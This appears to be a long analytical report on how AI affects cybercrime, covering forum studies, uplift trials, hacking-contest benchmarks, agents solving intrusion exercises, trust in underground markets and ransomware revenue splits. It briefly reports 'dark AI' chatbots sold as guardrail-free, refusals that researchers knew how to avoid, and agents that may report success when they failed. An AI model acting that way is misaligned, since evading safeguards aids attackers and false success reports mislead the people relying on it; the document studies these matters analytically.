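The language model did not classify the threads reliably. Hughes and colleagues had asked it to put each thread in one of five categories, including one for people whom AI had helped past a barrier. A first run on 100 threads looked acceptable, but fewer than five of them fell into the two categories about barriers and changed habits. In the full run, the model put 106 threads in the barrier category. The researchers read its selections and found that about 80% related to AI and vibe coding, but the specific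 category was almost always wrong. The 106 threads therefore can't be used to count novices whom AI had helped.

The model's selection was also skewed towards long, detailed discussions of vibe coding, because the researchers had asked for those. The random samples showed that other uses of AI, such as mass-producing blog posts for advertising money, were far more common. Anyone who read only the model's selection would have overestimated how much AI was changing the way criminals program.

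In the threads studied, people who could already program found AI useful for ordinary coding jobs, which they broke into small steps. Many of the success stories came from members' legitimate work or hobbies. One member warned that someone who lacked the basics of programming would not know which part of a program had broken and would struggle even to ask the model to fix it. When a less skilled member posted instructions for disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that a security analyst should celebrate if this was the next generation of malware.

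Newcomers often looked for free access to "dark AI", meaning chatbots that sellers claim to have stripped of guardrails. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that these tools taught newcomers to hack or helped them produce working software. The sellers of one such product admitted it was just an unrestricted ChatGPT. Many newcomers also come to the forums for company and belonging, which a chatbot does little to provide.

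The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read 575 from the new period. Large numbers of forum members had started using Claude for coding from January, as legitimate programmers had. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful from it. Others announced that they had finished a piece of software with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it.

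These accounts are better evidence of people's beliefs about AI than of its actual effects. Hughes and colleagues point out that people judge their own productivity badly, and cite a study from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. Skilled offenders may be similarly overrating their gains. Novices who succeed with AI have little reason to keep posting beginners' questions, so their failures are probably easier to find than their successes.

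Hughes and colleagues answer that a method that worked would bring its owner money or prestige, so somebody would be selling it or showing it off. That is persuasive for specialised tools, but less so when an ordinary subscription is enough, because there is then little to sell. They saw this with some simple bots, when members asked for one and others told them to use a legitimate company's agent.

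### Forums that vet their members

Anyone could join the forums in that collection. Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026), in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, also covered forums that admit people by invitation or after vetting, including XSS, Exploit and RAMP. They used a search tool from Flare, where Paquette works, to find discussions of AI and its malicious uses between January and July 2025. The tool returned 12,707 threads. After reviewing a summary of each, they kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums.

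Dupont and colleagues rated 39.9% of the threads as showing low technical expertise, 28.2% medium and 31.9% high. A low rating meant that nobody in the thread seemed to know more about AI than how to use an ordinary chatbot. The ratings therefore reflect the knowledge of AI shown in a thread rather than anyone's skill at breaking into networks, so an experienced intruder who was new to AI could appear in a low-rated thread.

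The opinions in these threads resemble those on the open forums. A French forum member with some experience called AI a huge time saver, but found it frightening to imagine a beginner with such powerful tools. A malware author on another forum thought AI had lowered the barrier a little for simple scripts and phishing emails, but that good malware still took advanced knowledge. They then wondered whether they were just defending their job.

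Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at a stage of "experimental curiosity", with expertise confined to a small core of innovators. They expected AI to help more with fraud and social engineering than with writing malware. Their conclusions are easier to believe because Flare, which sells information about cyber threats, would have more to gain from alarming ones.

But Dupont and colleagues warn that even on a vetted forum, members may keep their most valuable knowledge to themselves, and that some posters are undercover analysts. Their data also end in July 2025, before the intrusions by Aurora, INC and Rhysida affiliates in which investigators found AI agents. Forum posts would have been a poor way to discover those affiliates, who kept their chats with agents on their own servers.

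### How the trial and the forums can both be right

The trial compared people with AI to people without it, while forum members compared AI with the tools they already used. A chatbot may teach a novice on a forum a lot about networks and still be less useful to them than a free script. RAND would count that learning as uplift even though the novice would be disappointed with the chatbot.

RAND's participants also had a target and a clear goal, and knew that a solution existed. An offender has to find someone worth attacking and then turn the attack into money. AI could help novices with RAND's exercise without helping them find victims or make money. The forum members who finished software but couldn't sell it had this problem.

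RAND's volunteers also differ from offenders. A volunteer faces no risk of arrest and stops after eight hours, while an offender can work on a problem for weeks and ask others for help. With the extra time, a determined novice could gain more from AI than the volunteers did, or could learn the same things without it. Some people join hacking forums because they hope to avoid learning, and they may give up on a chatbot sooner than someone who volunteered for a hacking study.

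"Skilled" also means different things. Hughes and colleagues mostly describe people who can program, and many of the forums they studied are devoted to advertising schemes and romance scams. Those people may have no more experience of company networks than RAND's technical participants. Neither source shows how much an experienced ransomware affiliate gains, although such affiliates cause much of the harm.

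### How skilled teams gain

Hacking contests include people much closer to that level. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares teams in an online contest that the training company held in November 2025. Over three days, 120 teams directing AI agents and 958 teams without AI attempted the same 36 challenges. The table shows how many times better the AI teams did.

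| Teams compared | Rate of solving challenges | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times higher | 1.4 times faster |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times higher | 1.4–1.7 times faster |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times higher | 2.9 times faster |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times higher | 4.1 times faster |

AI was associated mainly with solving more challenges across all teams, but more with speed among the best teams. The best team without AI solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32, so the strongest people had little room to solve more but could still save time.

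These figures are much weaker evidence that AI caused the difference than RAND's, because teams chose whether to use AI, and those that did may already have been better prepared. If Hack The Box ranked each side separately, the top 5% of AI teams was only six teams. The company also calculated a ratio for each challenge and averaged the ratios, so a challenge that very few human teams solved could raise the average a lot. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without it, a smaller advantage than 3.2 times.

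In RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more speed than technical people, but in this contest the best teams gained most. The difference may come partly from the tools. RAND's participants worked with chatbots, while the contest teams directed agents, and an expert can quickly recognise a promising result and send an agent in the right direction. The difference may also come from chance, since RAND's speed results were not statistically significant and there were few top AI teams.

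Skill with AI seems to matter separately from skill at hacking. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people at a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They surveyed participants before and after the contest, and read 2,299 messages exchanged with a chatbot. Teams gave the chatbot increasingly large tasks as the contest went on. Participants with more expertise gave it richer technical detail, while less expert participants often repeated a request, hoping for a better answer.

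In a study by Tang and colleagues, some people who knew little about security but had used AI a lot earned competitive scores, while others with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges. This could mean that a novice who is good with AI can outperform a more knowledgeable person who is not. But the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so the measure also includes some hacking experience. The groups were also small. The top category for AI had nine people, and the top category for security had three.

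### When the agent does the whole job

At the same contest, Tang and colleagues also let agents work alone, testing four agent programs with three Claude models each. The best combination scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, which would have put it second among the human teams, and its model fees came to $96.32. With the weakest model, all four programs did about equally badly, so a good program could not make up for a poor model.

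Tang and colleagues concluded that teams' weak prompting often limited how many challenges they solved more than the models' reasoning did. An agent avoids this problem because it writes its own prompts. A novice might therefore do better by handing an agent the whole job than by directing a chatbot one step at a time. If so, RAND's trial, in which people had to direct the model themselves, could greatly understate what novices can achieve with agents.

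RAND's own follow-up supports this. Sperisen and colleagues gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, both from early 2026. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, including those that nearly all the participants had failed. Solving them all cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a program froze.

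If anyone can now complete the harder chains by starting an agent, novices and technical people gain about the same, because nearly everyone in both groups had failed them. Their different skills would no longer affect whether they completed the exercise, but might still affect what they did next.

However, researchers who knew the exercises, rather than novices, ran the agent in the follow-up, and they could recognise a frozen program and restart it. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find installing Claude Code daunting, though a chatbot can help with that too. A novice might also give up early or believe a false report of success. Some would run into refusals that a researcher knew how to avoid.

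AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* also provides evidence that agents need less human skill. Researchers tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of them a 32-step attack on a company network. Models got further when the researchers let them process more text. Each tenfold increase in text added roughly the same amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker could therefore make up for some lack of skill by spending more, but each further gain of the same size would cost about ten times as much as the last.

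The models in RAND's original trial are now well behind, and even those in its follow-up are no longer the strongest available. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports an AISI estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, until December 2026, the tasks models could complete would have become about ten times longer.

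Sperisen and colleagues also stress that their practice systems were passive, with nobody watching for the intruder or trying to shut it out. Active defenders might give skilled offenders back some of their advantage, since an agent may still need the kind of correction that one Aurora attacker gave.

Anthropic has seen signs of the same change among people it has banned. The company concluded from the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied that AI can now link so many parts of an attack that older ways of telling high-risk users from low-risk ones work less well. A user's range of techniques used to be a fair guide to ability, but some of that range may now come from the model. However, Anthropic selected these accounts because it had enough detail to map their techniques, so they probably include more ambitious users than a random sample would.

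If agents make hacking skill common, other differences between offenders will matter more. An experienced affiliate already knows which companies pay and what to do with a network after taking it over. A novice with the same agent has to learn this or buy it from others. The novice may therefore gain more hacking ability but less income than the affiliate.

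## Whether agents reduce the need to trust other criminals

A criminal who buys access to a network from a stranger has no court to turn to if the stranger takes the money and vanishes. The seller is known only by a nickname and can easily adopt another. The buyer often learns only after paying whether a stolen login works, and may never learn how many other people have bought it. An affiliate who uses an AI agent to get access instead avoids the risk of being cheated by a seller. How much this helps depends on how often criminals cheat one another and how well their markets already deal with it.

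### Why fraud can empty a market

When buyers can't tell good products from bad, trade can stop even if every buyer and seller would gain from it. For example, sellers might value their stolen logins at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $100, while buyers would value each login 50% more. If the price is $80, only sellers who value their logins at less than $80 will offer them. The average login on sale is then worth $40 to its seller and $60 to a buyer, so buyers refuse to pay $80. If the price drops to $60, the sellers with better logins leave, and the average login is worth only $45 to a buyer. The price keeps falling until nobody trades. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad used car.

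In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* (2009), Herley and Florêncio applied this idea to the chat channels where criminals then traded stolen card numbers. The channels were full of "rippers", who took payment and delivered nothing. In one study they cite, 22% of the card numbers posted on a channel failed a simple arithmetic check that any genuine card number passes. The channel administrator's commands for checking cards did not work as advertised and may have been a way to steal the numbers.

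Herley and Florêncio compare this fraud to a tax on every purchase. In their example, a card number sells for $3.50 and a genuine one brings the buyer $35 on average. If buyers insist on doubling their money, those prices imply that rippers sell 80% of the numbers and so receive $2,800 of every $3,500 that buyers spend. The 80% is only an illustration, because none of the studies they reviewed had observed a completed sale.

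Criminals can avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with partners who have proved honest. Herley and Florêncio take this point from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that firms form when buying on the market is costly or uncertain. They expected the underground to split into two tiers. Organised groups would make most of the money, while the open channels would be left to newcomers, rippers and people selling things they could not use themselves. A newcomer with ordinary skills would struggle to move up, because an established group has no reason to share its profits with someone it can easily replace.

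### Two forums with different rules

Malware bought on underground markets often works and causes real losses, so at least some of these markets must function. In *Then and Now*, Allodi, Corradin and Massacci compare a forum that failed with one that seemed to thrive, and argue that criminals learned to design better markets when they moved from chat channels to forums.

The forum that failed was Carders.de, a mainly German-language forum for stolen cards whose database leaked in 2010. Members could give each other reputation points, and a higher-tier market was supposed to admit only people with at least 150 posts and four months' membership. The administrators did not enforce these rules, and most people who traded in the higher-tier market had started before their 150th post. Banned members had higher reputations on average than ordinary members. Known rippers (traders who cheat others)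 were approached privately about as often as honest traders, so buyers evidently could not tell them apart.

Even so, some people will keep buying in a bad market if they have no better option. Trade continued on Carders.de, where Allodi and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen private conversations and judged that 27 had ended in a deal.

The successful forum, given the pseudonym HackMarket.ru, was a Russian-language market for malware and attack tools. Applicants had to prove that they owned accounts on other underground forums. Only members with more than 30 posts could rate others, and nobody could give more than five points a day. Reputations on this forum were low for scammers and high for members of higher rank.

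The two forums differed in language, customers and goods, so comparing them cannot show which rule made the difference. *Where is Dmitry going?* (2024) summarises a broader study by Campobasso and others, which compared 28 features across more than 20 forums. Criminals who sold the most harmful tools and services tended to choose forums that vetted sellers or separated groups of members, and whose administrators' roles were not tied to trading.

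### Ratings, escrow, deposits, vouching and arbitration

Ratings give a seller something to lose. *Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) found that sellers with better ratings on an anonymous online drug market charged more and sold faster. *Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2022) studied something close to a natural experiment, in which one of the two largest drug markets suddenly disappeared and sellers who started again elsewhere lost their ratings. Prices fell by up to 9% on average, and a 1% higher rating raised the price by 1%. Ratings and prices took about three months to recover.

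Eschenbaum and Liebert calculate that drug sellers whom buyers could identify as good earned $1,650 more a week. If a seller who cheated lost that much each week for thirteen weeks while building a new rating, the loss would total about $21,000. That would discourage fraud over a few hundred dollars, but not over a large ransom. Drug buyers also place many small orders and can judge what arrives, while a ransomware partnership may involve a few very large payments.

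A rating may also measure the wrong thing. Searchlight Cyber describes a forum member with 1,135 reputation points, earned by sharing cracked tools and stolen accounts, and a known ransomware affiliate with 28, earned by buying access to networks. Some members might trust the affiliate more. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) found that a high reputation on Exploit, a prominent Russian-language forum, did not reliably mean many connections with other members. The study had reputation scores only for people who had started a discussion, so the pattern may not hold for everyone. According to Trend Micro's *Your Word Is Your Bond*, most underground forums rank members by reputation together with features such as account age, activity and how much money a member can provide to cover incidents.

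In escrow, a middleman receives the buyer's money and the seller's goods, then passes the goods to the buyer and the money to the seller. This protects both sides as long as the middleman is honest and competent enough to check what the seller has sent. ReliaQuest's *Why do users get banned from cybercriminal forums?* describes a dispute in which a buyer lost $210 because the seller had impersonated the forum's escrow service in private messages. A real intermediary can fail too. SecurityWeek reports that someone hacked an administrator's account on the forum Crdclub and used it to steer members to a fraudulent money transfer service.

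A market's administrators may themselves steal from its users. In March 2024, the administrators of Incognito, an online black market, carried out an exit scam, which means closing a business and keeping its customers' money. According to Trend Micro's *Bridging Divides, Transcending Borders*, they then revealed that users' messages had never been encrypted, and threatened to publish 557,000 orders unless users paid them. The fee rose with a seller's status.

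A forum member can leave a deposit as security, which the forum can use to compensate anyone the member cheats. Searchlight Cyber found a member of the forum Exploit who had deposited about 14 bitcoin. A deposit doesn't fully protect the other party in a deal worth more than the deposit, and the member has to trust the forum with the money.

Vouching relies on people who already have a reputation. An existing member recommends a newcomer, or the newcomer shows a history on other forums, as HackMarket.ru required. That check did not keep out Allodi and colleagues, researchers who joined in 2011 and were still undercover in 2014. A patient police officer could presumably do the same.

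When a deal goes wrong, a forum can hold something like a trial. On HackMarket.ru, the accuser had to supply evidence such as chat logs and payment records, and the accused had seven days to respond. Allodi and colleagues describe three cases:

| Sum in dispute | Length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $390 | 7 days | The accused never replied, and the forum banned them |
| $2,800 | 29 days | The accused could not show that the payment had reached the buyer's side, and the forum banned them |
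| $1,400 | 11 days | The accused showed that a technical fault had stopped them collecting the payment, and the forum took no action |

The harshest penalty in these cases was expulsion. That matters to a seller who wants to keep trading, but someone about to retire with a large sum can ignore it.

### When a ransomware brand breaks its word

Ransomware operators rely on their brands to convince affiliates that they will be paid and victims that the operator will keep its side of a deal. ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, was one of the most active ransomware services until the FBI seized several of its websites in December 2023. A few weeks later, an attack hit Change Healthcare, which handles medical claims and payments in the United States, and the company paid a $22 million ransom. An affiliate said that the operator had kept the money. A representative of ALPHV then announced that the group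 was closing and selling its source code.

Outsiders cannot check the affiliate's account, but an exit scam would have made financial sense. Under an 80/20 split, the operator would have kept $4.4 million and passed $17.6 million to the affiliate. To earn another $17.6 million from its 20% share, it would have needed affiliates to collect a further $88 million in ransoms. It had just lost its websites to the FBI and may well have doubted that it would last that long. Affiliates therefore have the least reason to rely on an operator's brand when the operator expects to lose that brand anyway.

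When British police and their partners took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found that the group had kept stolen data it had promised to delete, even after victims had paid, according to RUSI. Storing the data costs little, and the group might find a use for it later.

A free test decryption gives victims some evidence that the attackers have a working key. No test can show that every copy of a stolen file has been deleted, so victims must judge a promise to delete data almost entirely by the attackers' reputation. This matters more as extortionists give up encryption and rely on threats to publish stolen data.

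Victims also have to trust people they may never deal with directly. An affiliate whom the operator has cheated may still have the stolen data and a good reason to demand a second payment. Data can also move between services, as it did when a LockBit affiliate brought a victim's data with him from RansomHub.

### Making or buying

An affiliate should do a task in-house when that costs less than buying it, once the price includes the risk of being cheated. If one unknown seller in five is a ripper, the affiliate has to pay five sellers to get four working accesses. The cost of each working access is

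(price + cost of finding and checking a seller) ÷ (1 − chance of being cheated).

Suppose an affiliate can buy access to a company's network from a stranger for $1,500. Finding and checking each seller takes time worth $300, and 20% of sellers cheat, so the average cost of getting access is $1,800 ÷ 0.8, or $2,250. A broker the affiliate already knows charges $2,000, needs no checking and cheats 2% of the time, so the average cost is $2,000 ÷ 0.98, or $2,041. Breaking in without AI would take the affiliate time worth $3,000.

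An agent lowers the last of these costs. Each attempt might cost the affiliate $450 in fees and time. If half of the attempts work, each success costs $900 on average. The table shows what happens to the same affiliate as the market adjusts.

| Situation | Do it in-house | Buy from a stranger | Buy from a known broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has agents | $3,000 | $2,250 | $2,041 |
| Only the affiliate has an agent | $900 | $2,250 | $2,041 |
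| Brokers have agents too; strangers charge $500 and the known broker $700 | $900 | $1,000 | $714 |
| As above, but half of the strangers now cheat | $900 | $1,600 | $714 |

When only the affiliate has an agent, doing the work in-house is by far the cheapest choice. Once brokers also use agents, an affiliate with a good broker goes back to buying from that broker. An affiliate who knows nobody reliable still does better alone, and the advantage grows if fraud becomes more common. In this example, agents replace strangers more readily than they replace established partners. Different prices could reverse the result, but a known broker would keep an advantage over a stranger because the affiliate spends nothing on searching and loses little to fraud.

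The sum leaves out some of the worst outcomes. A seller might be an undercover police officer, or might sell the same access to a rival who sets off an alarm, so using outsiders is more expensive than the table shows. But an affiliate who does unfamiliar work may alert the defenders and lose a victim whom a specialist would have kept.

Replacing several suppliers could help more than replacing one. If an attack depends on five outsiders, each of whom delivers 95% of the time, all five will deliver in only about 77% of attacks. If an agent replaces three of them and never fails, the figure rises to about 90%, but there is no gain if it fails at each of those three steps as often as the people did. An agent has no motive to steal the payment, but it can report success when it has failed, as the agents in the Sophos malware laboratory may have done. The affiliate then has to spend time checking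 the agent's work instead of a supplier's.

Members of open forums do not seem to have replaced other criminals with agents on any scale. In posts up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents for running the business side of cybercrime, and no market for AI services that would set up servers, manage botnets or cash out. In 2026, they saw some discussion of agents, mostly for dull administrative jobs. Closed groups may be further ahead.

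### Cheaper fraud between criminals

The technology that replaces a supplier can also help someone pose as one. To be convincing, an impostor needs an old account, a record of sensible posts and quick answers to customers' questions. A language model can produce the posts and answers at almost no cost.

Forum members have already noticed people using AI to fake expertise. Hughes and colleagues describe a spread of machine-written posts intended to build reputation, many of them long lists explaining basic security ideas. One member publicly mocked somebody who had changed their username and tone and then used AI to pose as a cryptocurrency expert. Several forums were struggling with waves of low-quality posts that chatbots had evidently written. Hughes and colleagues do not show how many of these attempts to look knowledgeable led to a fraudulent sale.

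Such posts weaken any rule that treats activity as a sign of commitment. Under HackMarket.ru's rules, somebody who wanted 20 accounts that could rate other members would have needed at least 620 posts. Writing those by hand is tedious, but a model could do it in an afternoon. The accounts could then give a seller up to 100 points a day. The forum's other rule, which required each account to have a provable history elsewhere, would be harder to beat. Forums that depend on post counts should therefore suffer more than those that depend on vetting.

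Arbitration could become harder as well, because it relies on chat logs and screenshots. Herley and Florêncio pointed out in 2009 that a seller could easily alter a screenshot of a bank balance. A cheat could use a language model to invent months of consistent conversation to go with it. Payment records on a public blockchain would still be hard to fake, but they do not show what the seller promised.

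Rippers now also offer fake access to Claude, which Hughes and colleagues saw more often on forums in 2026. Many members were reaching their usage limits and looking for cheap premium accounts, which helps explain the demand.

Buying directly from the developer avoids the reseller, but the developer can keep records and close the account. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts shows that this risk is real. The developer has no such control over an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run it on their own machines, but the user needs suitable hardware and is limited to what the model can do. In Hughes and colleagues' archive, forum members complained that the offline models they could run were slower and much less useful than the leading commercial ones.

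Agents could also make some kinds of cheating easier to detect. A buyer might have an agent inspect a program for a hidden back door before using it, which would have helped the phishers whose purchased kits secretly sent stolen passwords to the kits' authors. A forum's moderators could use a model to look for accounts that share a writing style and may belong to one person. Better checks would make fraud less profitable by making poor quality harder to hide, although cheats could use the same models to vary their writing style. Buyers still cannot check whether a seller will deliver next month or has sold the same login to somebody else.

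If fakes improve faster than checks, groups whose members already know one another will probably benefit. The result would be the two-tier market that Herley and Florêncio predicted, with participants in the lower tier losing even more to cheats. Newcomers would find it harder to prove themselves, even if agents had made them more capable, because a model could not quickly produce an experienced affiliate's record of years of completed deals.

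Closed groups have trust problems of their own, as the leaks from Conti and Black Basta showed. Agents could let such groups employ fewer people who might leak messages, steal or talk to the police. But agents leave detailed records of plans that a human accomplice might have kept in their head.

### The ties that remain

Agents reduce the need for trust least when someone else has to hold the money. A launderer who receives a million dollars in cryptocurrency can keep it, whether a person or an agent made the transfer.

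Affiliates can reduce this risk by splitting a large sum into several smaller transfers, so that a dishonest exchanger can steal only one of them. An agent could keep track of the transfers, but affiliates would still have to trust each exchanger with a transfer. Using more exchangers also gives more people a chance to inform the police.

Criminals who use agents also still have to trust whoever supplies their servers. An agent can configure a server, but the owner can switch it off or give its contents to the police. Criminals who want a host that will ignore complaints have to trust its promise to do so. Running the model on a rented machine increases this dependence, because its instructions and records may be stored there too.

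An affiliate who leaves a ransomware service also has to convince victims without the service's reputation. If the encryption works, the affiliate can offer a test decryption to show that the files are recoverable. Victims have no such test for a promise to delete data, and a new group has no track record for them to judge. An agent could write a polished website and invent earlier clients, but a victim's professional negotiator may know which groups have kept their word and would notice that nobody had dealt with this one.

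LockBit's retention of stolen data may narrow the gap between well-known groups and unknown affiliates in negotiations over deletion. If victims conclude that even the best-known groups keep what they steal, a brand helps less in these negotiations, and an unknown affiliate loses less by working without one. Fewer victims may then pay either well-known groups or unknown affiliates.

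## How the proceeds would be shared between operators and affiliates

An affiliate who could manage without an operator may be able to win a larger share of each ransom just by threatening to leave. An operator who could manage without affiliates has the same advantage over them. AI agents could therefore change how the two sides divide the money even if they keep working together, and whoever gets more done with AI will not necessarily keep the extra income.

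### A simple bargaining model

As an illustration, suppose an attack earns 100 when an affiliate and an operator work together. Alone, the affiliate could earn 50 and the operator 10, so neither will accept less than that. Working together earns them an extra 40. If they split it equally, the affiliate gets 70 and the operator 30. In practice, the usual split is closer to 80/20.

| Situation | Affiliate alone | Operator alone | Extra from working together | Affiliate gets | Operator gets |
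|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| AI lets affiliates build their own ransomware and leak site | 80 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| Agents let operators do the intrusions | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| AI helps both sides equally | 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

In the third row, the affiliate could earn less alone than before because operators' agents would compete for the same victims. As a formula, for an attack that earns 100:

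affiliate's payment = 50 + ½ × (what the affiliate could earn alone − what the operator could earn alone)

Only the gap between the two alternatives matters, so AI that helps both sides equally leaves the split unchanged.

Suppose an agent lets the affiliate finish two attacks in the time one used to take, and the pair earns 200. If the agent also doubles what each side could earn alone, the affiliate gets 140 and the operator 60. The operator's income has doubled, even though the affiliate's agent did the extra work. But if the operator supplies the agent and affiliates lose it when they leave, the affiliate could still earn only 50 alone, and the operator 10. The affiliate then gets 120 and the operator 80. The affiliate earns more than before, but its share falls from 70% to 60%.

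The model leaves out rival operators. If another service offers an affiliate 90, the current operator has to match that offer or lose the affiliate, even if the affiliate would earn less alone. Competition between operators can therefore raise affiliates' share even without AI.

### Shares since Conti

For years, operators have let affiliates keep most of the ransom. Vumetric's *Ransomware-as-a-service groups rain money on their affiliates* (2023) reports affiliate shares of 80% at Qilin and 80–90% at BlackCat, and quotes a commentator who said affiliates were getting larger shares than before. The Gentlemen began advertising 90% in September 2025, according to Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026), an analysis of the group's chats and other files leaked in May 2026.

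| Service | Period | Affiliate's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | Until 2022 | 60–95%, most often 80% | Gray and colleagues |
| Qilin | 2023 | 80% | Vumetric |
| BlackCat | 2023 | 80–90% | Vumetric |
| LockBit | 2024–2025 | About 80% | Castaño and colleagues |
| Qilin | 2025 | 80–85% | Europol |
| The Gentlemen | From September 2025 | 90% | Check Point Research |

Affiliates' usual share of the proceeds has changed little since Conti. BlackCat was already offering them up to 90% in 2023, about two years before Anthropic described a criminal using an AI agent to extort 17 organisations, so agents cannot be the original reason affiliates get such good terms.

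Affiliates also won non-monetary concessions through their bargaining power. An industry insider interviewed in Black Kite's *Decoding Ransomware Affiliates* called ransomware "an affiliate market". Operators had become willing to help attack healthcare and non-profit organisations, which they had once treated as off limits.

Advertised percentages do not show how affiliates divide their share among themselves. The Gentlemen's administrator assigned victims to teams of two or three people, who split the affiliates' 90% of the ransom. In one negotiation, the group demanded $250,000 and settled for $190,000. The affiliates' share would be $171,000, or $57,000 each for a team of three. An affiliate whose AI agent replaced both teammates could keep the whole $171,000. This would triple the affiliate's income from the ransom without changing the advertised 90/10 split.

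### From affiliate to operator

The founder of The Gentlemen seems to have started as an affiliate. *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) quotes a Nord Security researcher who pieced the story together from forum posts. The founder apparently ran one of Qilin's top affiliate crews, fell out with Qilin over an unpaid cut and lost the dispute on an underground forum. He then set up a rival service and used the 90% share to lure former colleagues away.

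AI made part of this easier. The administrator told colleagues that he had built the service's management panel in three days with AI-assisted coding, but warned that anyone coding this way still had to understand what they were doing and correct the model's code. AI may therefore improve an experienced affiliate's alternatives much more than a beginner's.

The administrator ran the panel, wrote the ransomware, managed the servers, paid the members and took part in attacks. Check Point Research matched 29 attack campaigns to eight contact addresses, and the administrator's address appeared in four of the campaigns. In those four, he may have earned part of the affiliates' 90% as well as the operator's 10%.

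An affiliate who becomes an operator needs to recruit many other affiliates to come out ahead. If a crew collects $1 million in ransoms every three months and keeps 80%, it earns $800,000. An operator who takes 10% would need affiliates to collect $8 million in the same period to earn as much, and would still have to pay for servers and staff. The Gentlemen recruited enough affiliates to claim hundreds of victims, but few new services grow that fast.

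Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters also used ransomware from other services, such as Qilin and DragonForce, before announcing its own service in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Each new service gives affiliates another operator to work with, so if AI makes services easier to start, even affiliates who never build their own could benefit.

### Leaked ransomware and lone attackers

Leaked ransomware builders offer an earlier test of what happens when affiliates can get the software for free. A builder is the program that produces a copy of the ransomware for each attack. LockBit's builder leaked in September 2022, so anyone could use the ransomware without paying LockBit its 20% share.

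Affiliates kept using LockBit's service anyway, and more than two years later they were still giving it about 20% of each ransom, so they were evidently paying for more than encryption. In the bargaining model, free ransomware might raise what an affiliate could earn alone from 50 to 54, but that would raise the affiliate's share only from 70 to 72. An AI model that writes ransomware would make just as little difference. Agents that could also run a leak site and keep the servers working would change the split more.

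Some attackers already work without a brand or a reputation to offer victims. In Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), independent "lone wolf" attackers account for 6% of the cases the company handled in the third quarter of 2026, tying with The Gentlemen for first place on its list. However, lone wolves also ranked first in the previous quarter, and Coveware does not report how many of them used AI.

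The move away from encryption gives affiliates another reason to leave their operators. Leaked chats show that Silent Ransom Group largely stopped encrypting victims' networks and relied on stolen data instead. An affiliate who does the same no longer needs the operator's ransomware or decryption tool. This strengthens the affiliate's position whether or not anyone uses an AI agent. However, Coveware expects some groups to return to simpler disruptive attacks because income from stolen data is unpredictable.

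### Aurora's varying splits

Aurora has no standard split. With help from the blockchain company TRM Labs, CloudSEK (2026) traced two confirmed ransom payments and two others that probably came from separate victims. The recipients divided them 35/65, 21/79, 46/54 and 40/60. CloudSEK also learned from direct contact with people in the underground that Aurora negotiates the affiliate's cut for each victim, based on the size of the ransom and other factors such as the victim's revenue.

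This is closer to the bargaining model than a fixed percentage is. If the affiliate received the larger part each time, affiliates kept between 54% and 79% of the proceeds. In the model, if the proceeds are 100, a 54% share would mean that the affiliate could earn 8 more alone than the operator could alone, and a 79% share would mean 58 more.

CloudSEK does not identify which side received which part. If the operator received the larger part, affiliates kept only 21–46%. Some of the money from both parts later reached the same addresses, so the first division may not have been between an operator and an affiliate, or the two sides may have pooled their money before cashing out.

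Even on the more generous reading, Aurora's affiliates kept a smaller share than The Gentlemen's affiliates did. Sophos found that Aurora's core group gave its associates AI tools for their attacks, which may be one reason. In the model, an operator who supplies an agent that affiliates cannot get elsewhere can claim a larger share. Aurora's affiliates might also be less experienced, or the operator might have supplied the access to some victims. Four payments are too few to decide between these explanations.

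### Services instead of a higher percentage

Operators can also compete by helping affiliates collect larger ransoms. In 2025, Qilin offered in-house legal services and the now defunct group Global promoted AI chatbots, according to ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists. Both were meant to put more pressure on victims. Global's advertising does not show that a chatbot ever negotiated a settlement.

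A service that raises ransoms can be worth more to an affiliate than a larger share of each ransom. If Qilin paid affiliates 80% and The Gentlemen paid 90%, an affiliate would keep $800,000 of a $1 million ransom with Qilin and $900,000 with The Gentlemen. If Qilin's legal help raised the ransom to $1.15 million, the affiliate's 80% would be $920,000. The service would have to raise ransoms by at least 12.5% to make up for the lower share. Nobody has published evidence that Qilin's lawyers, if they exist, have that effect.

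Affiliates also look at whether an operator pays. In the leaked chats, The Gentlemen's administrator named DragonForce as one of only two rival programmes he would choose. He said it paid people, and that the only complaints he had heard were about its software. When someone mentioned another service, Anubis, he first asked what percentage it took.

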